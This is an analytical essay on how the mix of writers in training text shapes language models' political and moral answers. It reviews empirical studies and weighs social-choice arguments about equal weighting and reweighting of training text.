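The political stances of several open models closely match the stances in their training text. When researchers trained an existing model further on news scripted by the Chinese state, its answers became more favourable to the Chinese government, which shows that training text influences political answers. The evidence on moral judgments is weaker and doesn't yet show how much weight any group of writers has.

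### Left-leaning and right-leaning documents

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, studied three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, whose training collections are public and do not overlap. They drew random samples of 200,000 to 500,000 documents from five collections and used all of a sixth, smaller one, excluding code, mathematics and non-English text. Two language models then classified the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and non-political documents counted as neutral.

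| Collection | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining of OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining of OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Preference data | Post-training of OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |
| Demonstrations | Post-training of OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |

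OLMo 3's two post-training collections contain the least political text, but that text leans furthest left. The true ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning text may be higher than measured, because the classifiers recognised 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones when tested on news articles that people had labelled.

Ceron and colleagues counted documents rather than writers, so a high ratio doesn't by itself mean that some writers count for more than others. If everyone who writes about politics wrote the same amount and 64% of them leaned left, the ratio would also be about 1.77.

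The researchers then compared the text with the models on eight policy issues, including migration, the welfare state and environmental protection. If S documents support a policy and O oppose it, the text's stance is

(S − O)/(S + O),

which is 1 if all of these documents support the policy and −1 if all oppose it. To measure the models' stances on a similar scale, they used 239 statements from European voting advice websites. They put each statement to the models in 72 versions and took 30 answers to each version.

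Across seven pairings of a model with one of its training collections, the correlation between their stances averaged 0.88. For OLMo 3 and Falcon2, it ranged from 0.88 to 0.96. Pythia gave many invalid answers, and its correlation of 0.66 was not statistically significant.

Most of the match was there before post-training. After pretraining alone, OLMo 3 had a correlation of 0.92 with Dolma 3, and after supervised fine-tuning it had a correlation of 0.96 with the fine-tuning text. Post-training is therefore unlikely to be the only source of OLMo 3's political lean. The researchers had no post-training data to compare for the other two models.

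### What the correlation leaves open

With only eight issues, the 95% confidence interval for Falcon2 runs from 0.46 to 0.98, so the true match could be moderate or almost perfect.

The stances in the four pretraining collections are also similar to one another, with an average correlation of 0.96. If two collections correlate at 0.96 and a model correlates at 0.92 with one of them, its correlation with the other must be at least 0.77. A model will therefore appear to reflect collections it was not trained on, and testing all three models provides little more evidence than testing one.

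A model with only pretraining has learned only from text, so any real stance it has must come from that text. But the correlation can't show which documents matter. A few encyclopaedia entries might account for most of the stance, while thousands of blog posts with the same lean have very little effect. Ceron and colleagues describe the link as associative and say it doesn't establish that changing the data would shift a model's behaviour in proportion.

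Correlation also ignores scale. Suppose the text's stances on three issues are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. A model with stances of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 correlates perfectly with the text, and so does one with stances of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. A model with a correlation of 0.88 could therefore either reproduce the division of opinion in its text or greatly exaggerate the majority's side.

### Adding text to a trained model

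To find out whether text causes answers, researchers would ideally change a model's training text and train it again from the beginning. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, considered this too expensive and used an approximation. They took Llama 2, a Meta model that had seen relatively little Chinese, and trained copies of it further on three kinds of Chinese documents:

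- news articles that the government had scripted
- other state-controlled news, matched to the scripted articles by topic and date
- a random sample of Chinese web pages from CulturaX, a cleaned collection derived from Common Crawl.

Each copy then received the same kind of English post-training. The researchers gave the copies 144 prompts about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics and compared their answers with those of a model without the extra text. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the retrained model gave the more favourable answer to a Chinese prompt almost 80% of the time. The other two sets of documents also made answers more favourable, but less so. Since the unscripted articles covered similar events, subject matter alone can't explain the effect of the scripted ones.

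Some answers changed completely. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on web pages answered that it is, but the copy trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy.

This is much better evidence of cause than a correlation, but it doesn't measure weight. The 80% figure counts how often an answer became more favourable, and many small shifts could produce it as easily as a few large ones. The 6,400 articles were a tiny fraction of Llama 2's training text. Their large effect may be due to the shortage of competing text, since a writer's weight depends on how much others have written in the same context. Text may also count for more when a model learns it last, in which case a group's share of the tokens would be a poor measure of its influence.

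The scripted articles are an example of unequal weight because a script from one government office can enter the training text many times under other people's names. Waight and colleagues found that 3.1 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, or 1.64%, shared long passages with state-coordinated media, even though CulturaX's developers had removed duplicates. Among documents that mention particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites.

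Commercial models behave as one would expect if they had learned from such text. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to Chinese and English versions of the same questions. They judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time for questions about China, and about half the time for questions on other subjects. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, models also tended to favour the government more in the local language where the media were less free. According to Good Authority, a political science website, an audit of GPT-5.5 in 38 countries shows the same pattern.

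All of this concerns politics, and whether China is an autocracy is partly a factual question. Williams and colleagues came closer to moral questions when they changed Phi-3 Mini's survey answers by training it further on forum posts. In both experiments, the researchers trained a finished model on more text, so neither shows what would have happened if the original training text had contained a different mix of writers.

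### Moral judgments in six languages

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open models on moral questions in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The researchers took two sets of questions with answers from English sources and one with answers from Chinese annotators, and translated each into the other languages. The fourth set, UniMoral, contains judgments collected separately from speakers of all six languages, so they could compare a model's answers in Hindi, for instance, with the majority view of Hindi-speaking annotators. They measured agreement with weighted F1, a measure of accuracy that is 1 when every answer matches.

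| Language | Score against local judgments |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

A score of 0.32 looks more like trouble with the task in Hindi than a sign that the models were judging Hindi dilemmas by English standards. On yes-or-no questions where both answers are equally common, random guessing scores about 0.5 and giving the same answer every time scores 0.33. English and Hindi speakers presumably agree on many moral questions, so a model that applied English standards competently should do better than that.

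The results on the Chinese questions support the same conclusion. The models matched the Chinese annotators best when the questions were in Russian, with a score of 0.51, and did slightly better in English than in Chinese. Differences in how well the models handle each language are a simpler explanation than Russian or English morals, which would not obviously bring a model closer to Chinese judgments. These differences may themselves be due to unequal amounts of training text.

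Farid and colleagues also examined how Qwen-3.5-27B, the best-scoring model, explained its answers. They used another language model to sort the explanations by ethical theory. Utilitarian reasoning, which judges actions by their consequences, was the most common kind in every language except Hindi, where reasoning from duties was most common. A general tendency to weigh consequences may therefore carry over from one language to another. However, this result comes from one model, and a human expert checked only 40 of the explanations, in English and Hindi.

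The researchers searched the training text of another model, OLMo 2, for passages that matched its answers word for word. Only about 3.1% of the tokens in its English answers were part of such a match. Over 90% of the documents found for English answers came from a single large web crawl. Most of the documents with a web address were in the same language as the answer, about 97% for English answers and 89% for Chinese ones.

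The small overlap shows that the model rarely copied the training text, but the text may still have influenced it a lot. A model that averages over thousands of writers will seldom repeat a long passage from any of them. A match can also come from a stock phrase unrelated to the verdict, and Farid and colleagues caution that matches don't identify the cause of a judgment.

In an earlier paper, *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, Aksoy (2024) asked whether models impose English moral norms on other languages. Four older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, completed a 36-item questionnaire about moral values 100 times in each of eight languages. The scores varied with the language and the model, and Aksoy concluded that the models do not simply impose English norms.

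The data are also consistent with English norms carrying over, because the differences between English and the other languages were not statistically significant for most of the values. Where a model's answers do differ between languages, it has not necessarily adapted to local people. The models' scores were further from those of human respondents in Arabic and Japanese than in English. Aksoy's results and those of Farid and colleagues are compatible if changing the language changes a model's answers without reliably bringing them closer to local views.

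### Models built for other cultures

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, did not find that models trained on a lot of Arabic or Chinese text give answers closer to those of Arabs or Chinese people, as they should if a model's values come from its training text. They asked 12 models ten survey questions and placed the answers on the map of cultural values that earlier studies had used. All ten models they could place landed in the self-expression half of the map, where earlier studies had also found Western models. The ten included four Chinese-developed models, three of them from the Qwen family.

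AceGPT, a model with extra training on Arabic text, refused to answer a question about national pride, so it had no position on the map. As an illustration, Nguyen and Ahmad used the midpoint of the scale in place of the missing answer. This put AceGPT near countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, and not near any Middle Eastern or North African country. Nguyen and Ahmad do not endorse this method, and because the position depends on an invented answer, it is weak evidence that Arabic training failed to move the model towards Arab values.

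The Chinese models are a more serious problem for the idea that values follow training text, but all the questions were in English. The earlier weighted average implies that an ideal model would answer them as English writers do, however much Chinese text it had learned from. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that a large amount of Chinese text shifts a model's values in every language, but it doesn't show how the same models would answer in Chinese.

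Nguyen and Ahmad also doubt that such surveys can place individual models accurately. Giving the instructions a friendly or combative tone moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, about as far as some countries are from each other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about whether homosexuality is justifiable in 25 of 29 rewordings. For each model and question, the researchers added the variation between repeated runs to the variation between wordings, then divided the sum by the spread of answers across models. This ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 pairs, so in those cases the noise was larger than the differences between models.

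This ratio also rises when the models agree. If a dozen models gave nearly the same answer because they had all learned from similar text, the spread between their answers would be small, and even a little noise would exceed it. A high ratio therefore means that the survey can't detect differences between the models, though the position they share may still be measured accurately.

### How to separate the explanations

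Nguyen and Ahmad think the models' Western position reflects their training text less than it reflects the test, a short set of questions in English. Post-training is another possible explanation. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025), researchers tuned two multilingual models towards left-wing or right-wing views using only English data. Ceron and colleagues report that steering a model's leaning in one language also affected its political opinions in others. This supports the earlier suggestion that English-speaking raters can influence answers in other languages.

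That transfer would be hard to explain unless the languages shared something inside the model. This supports Farid and colleagues' view that models learn general moral abstractions and apply them across languages. If so, Hindi writers might have little influence even on Hindi answers, because the model would have formed its ideas of harm and duty mostly from English.

These explanations can all be true at once, and comparing existing models does little to separate them. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that the region where a developer is based affects the training text, the languages the model supports and the rules for moderating its output.

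An experiment could apply the exchange test directly. Suppose two groups of writers disagree about gambling, and group A supplies 90% of the text on the subject while group B supplies 10%. Researchers would train one set of models on this text and a second set on a version that swaps the groups' judgments but keeps the amount each group writes and everything else the same. They would question both sets before and after giving them the same post-training.

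| Main source of the answers | Effect of swapping judgments in the pretraining text | Effect of changing post-training | Effect of changing the question format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of the pretraining text | Large before and after post-training | Small | Small |
| Post-training | Large at first, small after post-training | Large | Small |
| The survey instrument | Small | Small | Large |

The researchers could test for shared abstractions by swapping the judgments only in the English text and asking the questions in Hindi. If the Hindi answers changed too, people who write in English would have influence over them.

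Varying group B's share from zero to 100% would also show which rule the model approximates. The answers would change gradually under a lottery among writers, but flip once that share passed one half under weighted majority voting. Llama 2's answers shifted after a few thousand articles, but one can't tell the two patterns apart without a measure of how far the answers moved.

The experiment could be done with small models. Abreu and colleagues, for instance, could replace some of their simulated experts' facts with moral judgments. A large model might combine the same text differently, however.

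### Whether one viewpoint dominates

Researchers can test one prediction without training a model. If a single person or bloc held more than half the weight and the model always followed the majority, the model's judgments would be as consistent as that person's or bloc's. Judgments about which of two acts is worse are consistent if they contain no cycles, such as x being worse than y, y worse than z, and z worse than x.

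Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, looked for such cycles in five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used seven kinds of wrongdoing, such as physical harm, unfairness, disloyalty and disrespect for authority. For each of the 21 possible pairs, the models chose the worse of two short scenarios. The researchers repeated this at six levels of severity and with the scenarios in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. They read the probability of each choice directly from the model and applied three tests.

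| Test | Sets that passed |
|---|---|
| On every pair, the choice that fits one ranking has a probability of at least 50% | 36 of 60 |
| On every pair, the choice that fits one ranking has a probability of at least 90% | 8 of 60 |
| The probabilities fit a lottery among several rankings | 13 of 60 |

A dictator with firm views should pass the 90% test almost every time. GPT-5.2 passed it in six of its 12 sets, and the other four models together passed it in only two of their 48. Reversing the order of the scenarios also changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented one, in 26 of 30 comparisons, whereas someone who thinks physical harm is worse than disloyalty will think so whichever comes first.

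So these models don't behave as if one firm ranking decided everything. This is only modest evidence against a dominant viewpoint, since a strong preference for the first or second option could hide an underlying ranking. The models also had to answer at once, and might have been more consistent if they had been able to reason first.

The lottery test bears on the random dictatorship described earlier. If every writer has a consistent ranking and the model draws one writer with fixed chances, its probabilities must satisfy

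P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

for any three acts. Only 13 sets passed the full test, which includes this condition, but a lottery could still be at work. The chances may differ from pair to pair, because some people write more about loyalty and others more about harm. Sharpening the probabilities can also break the condition. Suppose they are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, so that the left-hand side is 0.8. At a temperature of 0.5 they become about 0.69, 0.69 and 0.31, and the left-hand side rises to about 1.08. Post-training that exaggerates majorities could have the same effect.

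When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, most of the disorder disappeared. Four of the five models now had a complete ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. Yet the averaged rankings matched none of the individual sets. A small example shows how averaging can create a ranking from two cycles:

| | x over y | y over z | x over z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
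| First set | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | Cycle |
| Second set | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 | Cycle |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | x, then y, then z |

Here, inconsistent sets of choices produce a consistent average, which is the reverse of the discursive dilemma, where people with consistent views produce inconsistent majority judgments. An auditor who saw only the average might conclude that a single moral outlook governs the model.

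Averaging over both orders is also useful because it cancels a preference for whichever option comes first. Some of the ranking does appear in the separate sets, and physical harm came first or second in 28 of the 36 sets that had a ranking. But people had rated the physical harm scenarios as more severe than the disloyalty scenarios at every level, so the models may have been responding to severity rather than to the kind of wrong.

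Passing such tests wouldn't establish a dictatorship either. Majority judgments are also consistent when people's views follow certain patterns, and a developer can train a model to be consistent. Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, found some consistency in older models. Each of 39 models answered the same five moral questions up to 161 times, choosing from a different list of 100 combinations of answers each time. Seven models were more consistent than 95% of simulated random choosers, while about two would be by chance. Their estimated ideal answers were close to the middle of the scale. A model could end up there by balancing writers who disagree, or because its developer trained it not to take sides.

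## Whether every person's judgment should count the same

Violating the anonymity condition is a fault only if people's moral judgments ought to count equally. The argument that they should is strongest when someone decides on other people's behalf. It is weaker when the judgments are evidence about a question with a right answer, because some people may be better judges than others. In neither case does the argument support weighting people by how much they have written.

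### Political equality and May's theorem

The usual argument for equal weight is that people are equals, and it does not assume that they are equally wise. According to *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision Making*, political theorists widely consider equal weight for each person's opinion to be the defining feature of democracy. It quotes the political scientist Robert Dahl on the equal intrinsic worth of all human beings. Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, describe a version in which people who share institutions owe one another equal respect, so those institutions should be democratic and give equal consideration to everyone's interests.

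May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, worked out what equality implies for a choice between two options. As List and Pettit state the theorem, majority voting is the only rule that meets four conditions. It gives a result, possibly a tie, for every combination of votes. It is anonymous, and it is neutral, so if everybody switches sides, the result switches too. It is also positively responsive, so an extra vote for an option breaks a tie in its favour and never makes a winning option lose.

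The proof starts from anonymity, under which only the number of votes on each side matters. If the two sides are equally large and everybody switches, the numbers don't change, so the result can't either. But neutrality requires the result to switch, so it must be a tie. Now suppose that people who think gambling wrong outnumber the others by three. If three of them abstained, there would be a tie. When one of them returns, the tie breaks in favour of "wrong", and the other two can only add to the lead, so the larger side wins.

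May's theorem assumes anonymity without justifying it. If that condition is dropped, any weighted majority rule with positive weights satisfies the others, including one that gives Anna three votes and Bala, Carmen, Dana and Emre one each. The theorem also covers only a single choice between two options, and majority voting on logically connected propositions can produce contradictions.

Equality doesn't require majority rule either. *Democracy, political equality, and majority rule* (2010) makes this point with lottery voting, the random dictatorship described earlier, in which every voter has an equal chance of deciding the outcome but the majority may lose.

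### What may travel with a judgment

People who argue for unequal weight base it on some feature of a person, such as reliability or having a lot at stake. Such a rule fails the exchange test because its result can change when people swap only their judgments. It passes a looser test in which they also swap the feature. If Anna and Bala exchange both their judgments and their reliability, a rule that weights people by reliability gives the same result as before.

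The looser test is so easy to pass that it isn't much of a safeguard. A rule that weighted people by height would pass it, and so does training on pooled text, provided that people swap the amount they write along with their views. The more important question is whether a feature like height or amount of writing is a good reason to give someone extra weight.

### Reliability

Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 concerns questions with a right answer. If people judge independently and each has the same chance, above one half, of being right, then the majority is more likely to be right as the group grows, and almost certain to be right when the group is very large.

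When people differ in reliability, equal votes are no longer the best method. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, show that a group is most likely to be right if it takes a weighted majority in which a person with a chance p of being right has a weight proportional to

log(p/(1 − p)).

This assumes that judgments are independent and that both answers are equally likely beforehand.

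Suppose three people judge moral questions correctly with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. The first thinks gambling is wrong and the other two disagree. If gambling is wrong, the chance of this pattern is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it isn't, the chance is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. So the first person is four times as likely to be right as the other two. The judgment of someone who is right with probability p multiplies the odds of their answer by p/(1 − p). Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into a sum, in which each person's judgment has weight log(p/(1 − p)).

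| Reliability | p/(1 − p) | Weight (natural logarithm) | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.20 | 73% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.41 | 13.5% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.41 | 13.5% |

The best rule here is to let the expert decide alone, which is right 90% of the time, compared with 79% for simple majority. The expert could be outvoted only if six or more people with a reliability of 0.6 all disagreed. In a group of five with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, Shapley and Grofman find that the best weights are right 92.7% of the time, compared with 90% for either expert alone and 87.7% for simple majority. The weights do better because the three weaker judges decide when the experts disagree.

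### Whether volume could stand in for reliability

For the amount of text to be a good weight, a person with k times another's weight would need odds of being right equal to the other's odds raised to the power k. The table applies this to three inequalities in weight from the earlier examples and audits, assuming that the person with less weight is right 60% of the time.

| Who has more weight | How many times more | Reliability that would justify it |
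|---|---|---|
| A Czech speaker over an English speaker | About 4 | 84% |
| Anna over Carmen, if Anna writes nine times as much | 9 | 97% |
| An English speaker over a Kinyarwanda speaker | More than 100 | Fewer than one error in 400 quadrillion judgments |

The last figure is less absurd if the person with less weight is right barely more than half the time. If Kinyarwanda speakers were right 51% of the time, a hundredfold difference in weight would require English speakers to be right about 98% of the time. But nobody has evidence for either figure, or that Czech speakers are much better moral judges than English speakers. The formula gives zero weight only to people who are right exactly half the time, whereas Bala has zero weight because he hasn't published anything, which isn't evidence of how good his judgment is.

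A defender of unequal weights might answer that people who write more about a subject are more reliable on it, since those who write a lot about ethics have probably thought about it more than most. That may be true of some of them, but others may be propagandists or paid by the page. Quality filters look more promising than volume because they favour careful writing, but they resemble John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people several votes, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject.

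### Objections to weighting by reliability

Weighting by reliability makes sense only if moral questions have answers that don't depend on the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) says that both the existence and the nature of such answers are controversial, but that they need not be entirely independent of people. A jury theorem can still apply to moral facts that a society constructs, as long as the society has constructed them before the group decides.

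Even if there are right answers, someone has to identify the better judges. The philosopher David Estlund, whose argument the encyclopedia summarises, accepts that some people may be more competent than others, but denies that anyone can establish beyond reasonable doubt who the more competent people are. A university degree, for example, may be a misleading sign of competence. Estlund also holds that people who are left out could rightly object to being ruled by the rest.

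Weighting judgments by reliability leads to equal weights when there is no information about which judges are more reliable. Someone in that position should treat the judgments as interchangeable, so that their value as evidence doesn't depend on who made which one. This is the anonymity condition again, but here it follows from ignorance of the judges' reliability rather than from their equal worth.

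*Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), an early version of the weighting result, concerns people who have identical objectives and differ only in ability. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that when interests conflict, knowledge gives nobody a right to represent other people. Experts may still have more influence by persuading others, who then vote as they see fit. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would set a minimum for moral competence that can be defended in public, such as an age limit, and treat everybody above it alike.

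### Copies are not extra witnesses

The jury theorem assumes that people judge independently, which is a reason not to weight judgments by volume of text, even if everyone is equally reliable. Suppose 101 people are each right 60% of the time. If they judge independently, their majority is right about 98% of the time. If 51 of them copy one person's opinion, those 51 always form a majority, and the group is right only 60% of the time.

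Shapley and Grofman recommend treating people whose judgments depend on one another as a single voter. The 51 copies would then count as one independent voter, and the group would be right about 93% of the time. Likewise, a hundred reprints of one opinion column should count as one judgment.

Removing duplicate text deals with only part of the problem. Two people who never meet can still make the same mistake because they have read the same news or learned the same concepts. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call voter independence "notoriously violated". They prove a weaker theorem, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups.

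Writers in one language share many sources, so another thousand English pages may add little evidence to the first million. A smaller amount of text from people with different sources could add more per page. On this argument, the judgment of a person from a rarely heard group might deserve more than equal weight, provided the group is about as reliable as others.

### People with more at stake

Brighouse and Fleurbaey would replace equal power with power in proportion to stakes, meaning how far a decision affects a person's interests. They think equal votes show equal respect only when people have about the same at stake. When stakes are very unequal, equal votes let people with little at stake outvote those with the most to lose.

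Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, give an example of weighting votes by stakes, with three people and three proposals. Each proposal matters a great deal to a different person, who wants it, and very little to the other two, who don't. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one. If each person instead has three votes on the proposal that matters most to them and one on each of the others, all three pass.

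Weights of this kind can also prevent cycles. For each pair of options, Brighouse and Fleurbaey set a person's weight equal to the difference the choice makes to that person's interests, optionally with extra priority for people who are badly off. One option then beats another exactly when those who gain from it gain more in total than the others lose. This produces a numerical ranking, which can't contain a cycle. Fixed weights don't guarantee this unless one person holds more than half the total.

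Bachmann and colleagues doubt the value of anonymity for AI systems partly for this reason. Pooled text gives people more weight on the subjects they write about, but this reflects their stakes only roughly. Somebody whose family has lost its savings to gambling may write about little else. But casinos also have a lot at stake and can pay people to write, while those with the most to lose may lack the time or internet access. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also insist that strong feelings about an issue aren't enough to earn extra power.

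The political theorists Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca object that people with more property would get more votes. According to Angell and Huseby, Goodin and Tanasoca would instead give everyone the same total voting power and let people divide it among the decisions that affect them. Angell and Huseby reply that the amount of money at stake doesn't measure the strength of an interest, and that autonomy matters more to people who have little of it. They admit that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor people.

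Neither side of this dispute would support weighting people's judgments by how much text they write. In the earlier example, Anna and Carmen had equal weight on hurting animals, although the subject took up nine times as large a share of Carmen's writing. If each had the same total weight, divided among subjects in proportion to her writing, Carmen would have nine times Anna's weight on this one. Under a stakes rule, their weights would depend on how the answer affected them, regardless of what they had written.

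It is harder to say what anyone has at stake in a chatbot's answer to a moral question. The person asking may act on it in ways that affect others, but most people with a view on gambling will never notice an answer about it. Somebody would have to decide whose stakes count and by how much. Bachmann and colleagues think such decisions should be made democratically, for instance by a council that takes expert advice.

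### Minorities under equal weights

The same people can lose every time even under anonymity. Suppose eight people out of ten agree with one another on ten moral questions, and the other two take the opposite view on all of them. Majority voting treats all ten people alike, but the two lose on every question.

Giving the two people extra weight doesn't solve this. Each would need more than four times the weight of each of the others to win any question, and with that much they would win all ten, leaving the eight with none. When the two groups always disagree, no fixed set of weights lets each group win some of the questions.

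Other rules can give a minority influence without violating anonymity. Under an equal-chance lottery, the two would get their way on about two questions in ten. Bachmann and colleagues describe a more general standard of proportionality, under which a group that makes up x% of the stakeholders should be able to influence at least x% of the decisions. Concern for minorities is therefore a reason to consider alternatives to majority rule, but not necessarily to count people unequally.

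A lottery sometimes lets extreme views win. Saunders (2011), in *Combining Lotteries and Voting*, replies that extremists' support in ordinary elections may include protest votes from people who are sure the extremists will lose. If a single vote could decide the outcome, voters might choose more responsibly. This reply doesn't apply well to training text, because people who post outrageous opinions online usually write for other readers, without thinking that a model might repeat them.

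Protection may also depend on the kind of question. Brighouse and Fleurbaey treat individual rights as the limiting case of their principle, because only the individual has a stake in what they think or where they live. But a model's output labeling a minority's custom wrong does not forbid the custom, so the comparison with rights is imperfect.

### Three roles for human judgment

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) offers a way to decide when these arguments apply, by distinguishing three roles for annotators (the raters in post-training).

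Under *extension*, annotators apply the developers' own judgment to cases that the developers have no time to consider. OpenAI's researchers took this approach in 2022 when they described their system as aligned to their own preferences. They chose annotators partly by how often their labels agreed with the researchers' own, with a soft cutoff at 75%. Under extension, an annotator who disagrees with the developers has made a mistake, so the developers have no reason to count that judgment equally.

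In the *evidence* category, annotators help developers learn either a fact, such as whether an answer is harmful, or what a community believes. Coyne puts a 2022 Anthropic project in this category because its researchers let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

Under *authority*, annotators act as a small legislature. Developers have a reason to act on the annotators' judgments, right or wrong, because of whom the annotators represent. Coyne thinks this requires selecting annotators randomly or representatively from the population, and probably also requires developers to agree to be bound by the judgments.

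The roles have different implications for anonymity:

| Role | What makes a judgment count | Must people count equally? |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | It matches what the developers would say | No |
| Evidence about a moral fact | The person is a reliable judge | Only if reliability is equal or unknown |
| Evidence about a community's views | The person belongs to the community | Yes, across the community |
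| Authority | The person helps to represent the population | Yes, across the population |

In the last two rows, the people represented count equally, though the annotators may not. If a group supplies half as many annotators as its share of the population would warrant, each of them may need double weight. Coyne also mentions the view that small minorities should have some influence even when they are too few to be entitled to a representative. Giving them that influence would relax strict anonymity.

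When reasonable people persistently disagree on a question and no independent standard settles it, Coyne rules out evidence and leaves a choice between extension and authority. Whether gambling is wrong may be such a question. If so, a company could use its own judgment and take responsibility for the answer (extension), or let a representative group decide (authority). Anonymity would apply only if the company chose authority, although Coyne thinks democratic legitimacy favours that choice for decisions with a large impact.

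### Writers who never agreed to vote

Coyne's roles fit people whom developers recruit for a task. They fit Anna's blog posts less well, since she had no task when she wrote them.

She wrote without knowing what any developer thought, so she wasn't extending a developer's judgment. Developers can select text that suits them, but the selection is their own act and doesn't make her their delegate.

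She has no authority over the model either. Web writers are not a random or representative sample of the population, and developers haven't agreed to be bound by what these writers wrote. The writers also had no chance to act as representatives. Bachmann and colleagues cite research showing that people whose data trains AI systems often don't recognise this as a contribution, and typically have no meaningful influence over the terms.

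Evidence fits best, because something can be evidence without its author's agreement. Coyne suggests this when discussing systems in which a language model, rather than a person, judges whether an output breaks a written principle. The model uses its pretraining text as evidence of what words such as "harmful" mean and how people apply them. That evidence may reflect independent moral thinking, community standards or both.

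The web still has serious faults as evidence. It leaves out most of humanity, so it is a poor survey of what humanity thinks. It is also weak testimony about moral facts, because it includes many copies and nobody knows how reliable the people who wrote it are. These faults are good reasons to distrust the resulting answers, but they don't show that Carmen was wronged when the model gave Anna's posts more weight, since neither of them was casting a vote.

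Bala can make his complaint even if he has written nothing, because anyone can claim a say if a model's answers shape decisions that affect them. Their claim is against whoever decides how the model answers. Coyne warns that a company may shift responsibility by presenting annotators as independent while it keeps control of the result. A company could do the same with pretraining text by defending its model's moral answers as those of humanity, after choosing which pages to collect, filter out and repeat.

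## What reweighting can restore in principle

Developers already choose which pages to collect, filter out and repeat, so they could also choose how much each text counts. Reweighting can balance groups of people if each group has written something, but it can't supply the judgments of people who have written nothing. It also can't make individuals count equally unless the developer knows far more about the writers than web text reveals.

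### Weighting texts by group

The usual method comes from opinion polling, where statisticians call it post-stratification. As *balance* (2023), the paper behind a software package for correcting biased samples, explains, the pollster sorts people into groups after collecting their answers, then weights the groups to match their proportions in the population. Each item's weight is

its group's share of the population ÷ its group's share of the sample.

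Suppose a collection has 900 texts about gambling from group A and 100 from group B, and the two groups are equally large. Each text from A gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each text from B gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weights in each group then add up to 500. If 30% of A's texts and 80% of B's call gambling wrong, reweighting raises that view's share from 35% to 55%.

The weighted collection is less informative than a random sample of the same size, because half the result now depends on 100 texts. Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, use a standard formula for this loss. It divides the sample size by the sum of q²/p over all groups, where q is a group's population share and p is its sample share. Here the sum is 0.25/0.9 + 0.25/0.1 = 2.78, so the 1,000 texts are worth about as much as 360 drawn at random from the population. If each text is one voice,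 this is also the effective number of voices. Group B accounts for 2.5 of the 2.78. Hadfield and Konya point out that having too few people from a group reduces precision much more than having too many, since large weights also magnify the quirks of the few people sampled.

A group's weight depends on how much it writes about a subject, so the developer would have to balance the groups separately for each subject.

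### Groups without texts

Suppose a third group, C, is as large as each of the others but has no texts. Its weight would be one third divided by zero, which is undefined. The developer can leave C out and give A and B equal weight, which again gives 55%. But A and B are only two thirds of the population, so the true share could be anywhere from about 37%, if nobody in C thinks gambling wrong, to 70%, if everybody does. The texts therefore don't show which side has the majority.

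Wu (2022), in *Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples*, distinguishes two ways a survey can miss people. If a survey recruits visitors to a city's main shopping centres, most residents will not take part, but weighting can still work if it is reasonable to treat the visitors as a random sample of the city. If a survey requires internet access and an email address, people without them can never take part, and Wu sees "no simple fix" for that.

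Bala, who has published nothing, could be missing in either way. If people much like him publish, giving their texts more weight may bring the result closer to what it would be if he had written too. Reweighting can't do this if nobody like him publishes, because there are no such texts to weight.

### Two people for half the population

Suppose group A's 900 texts come from 900 people, while group B's 100 texts come from two people who wrote 50 each. The table shows how reweighting affects individual writers.

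| | Before reweighting | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Group B's share of the weight | 10% | 50% |
| Share of each writer in B | 5% | 25% |
| Share of each writer in A | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| Effective number of voices | 169 | 8 |

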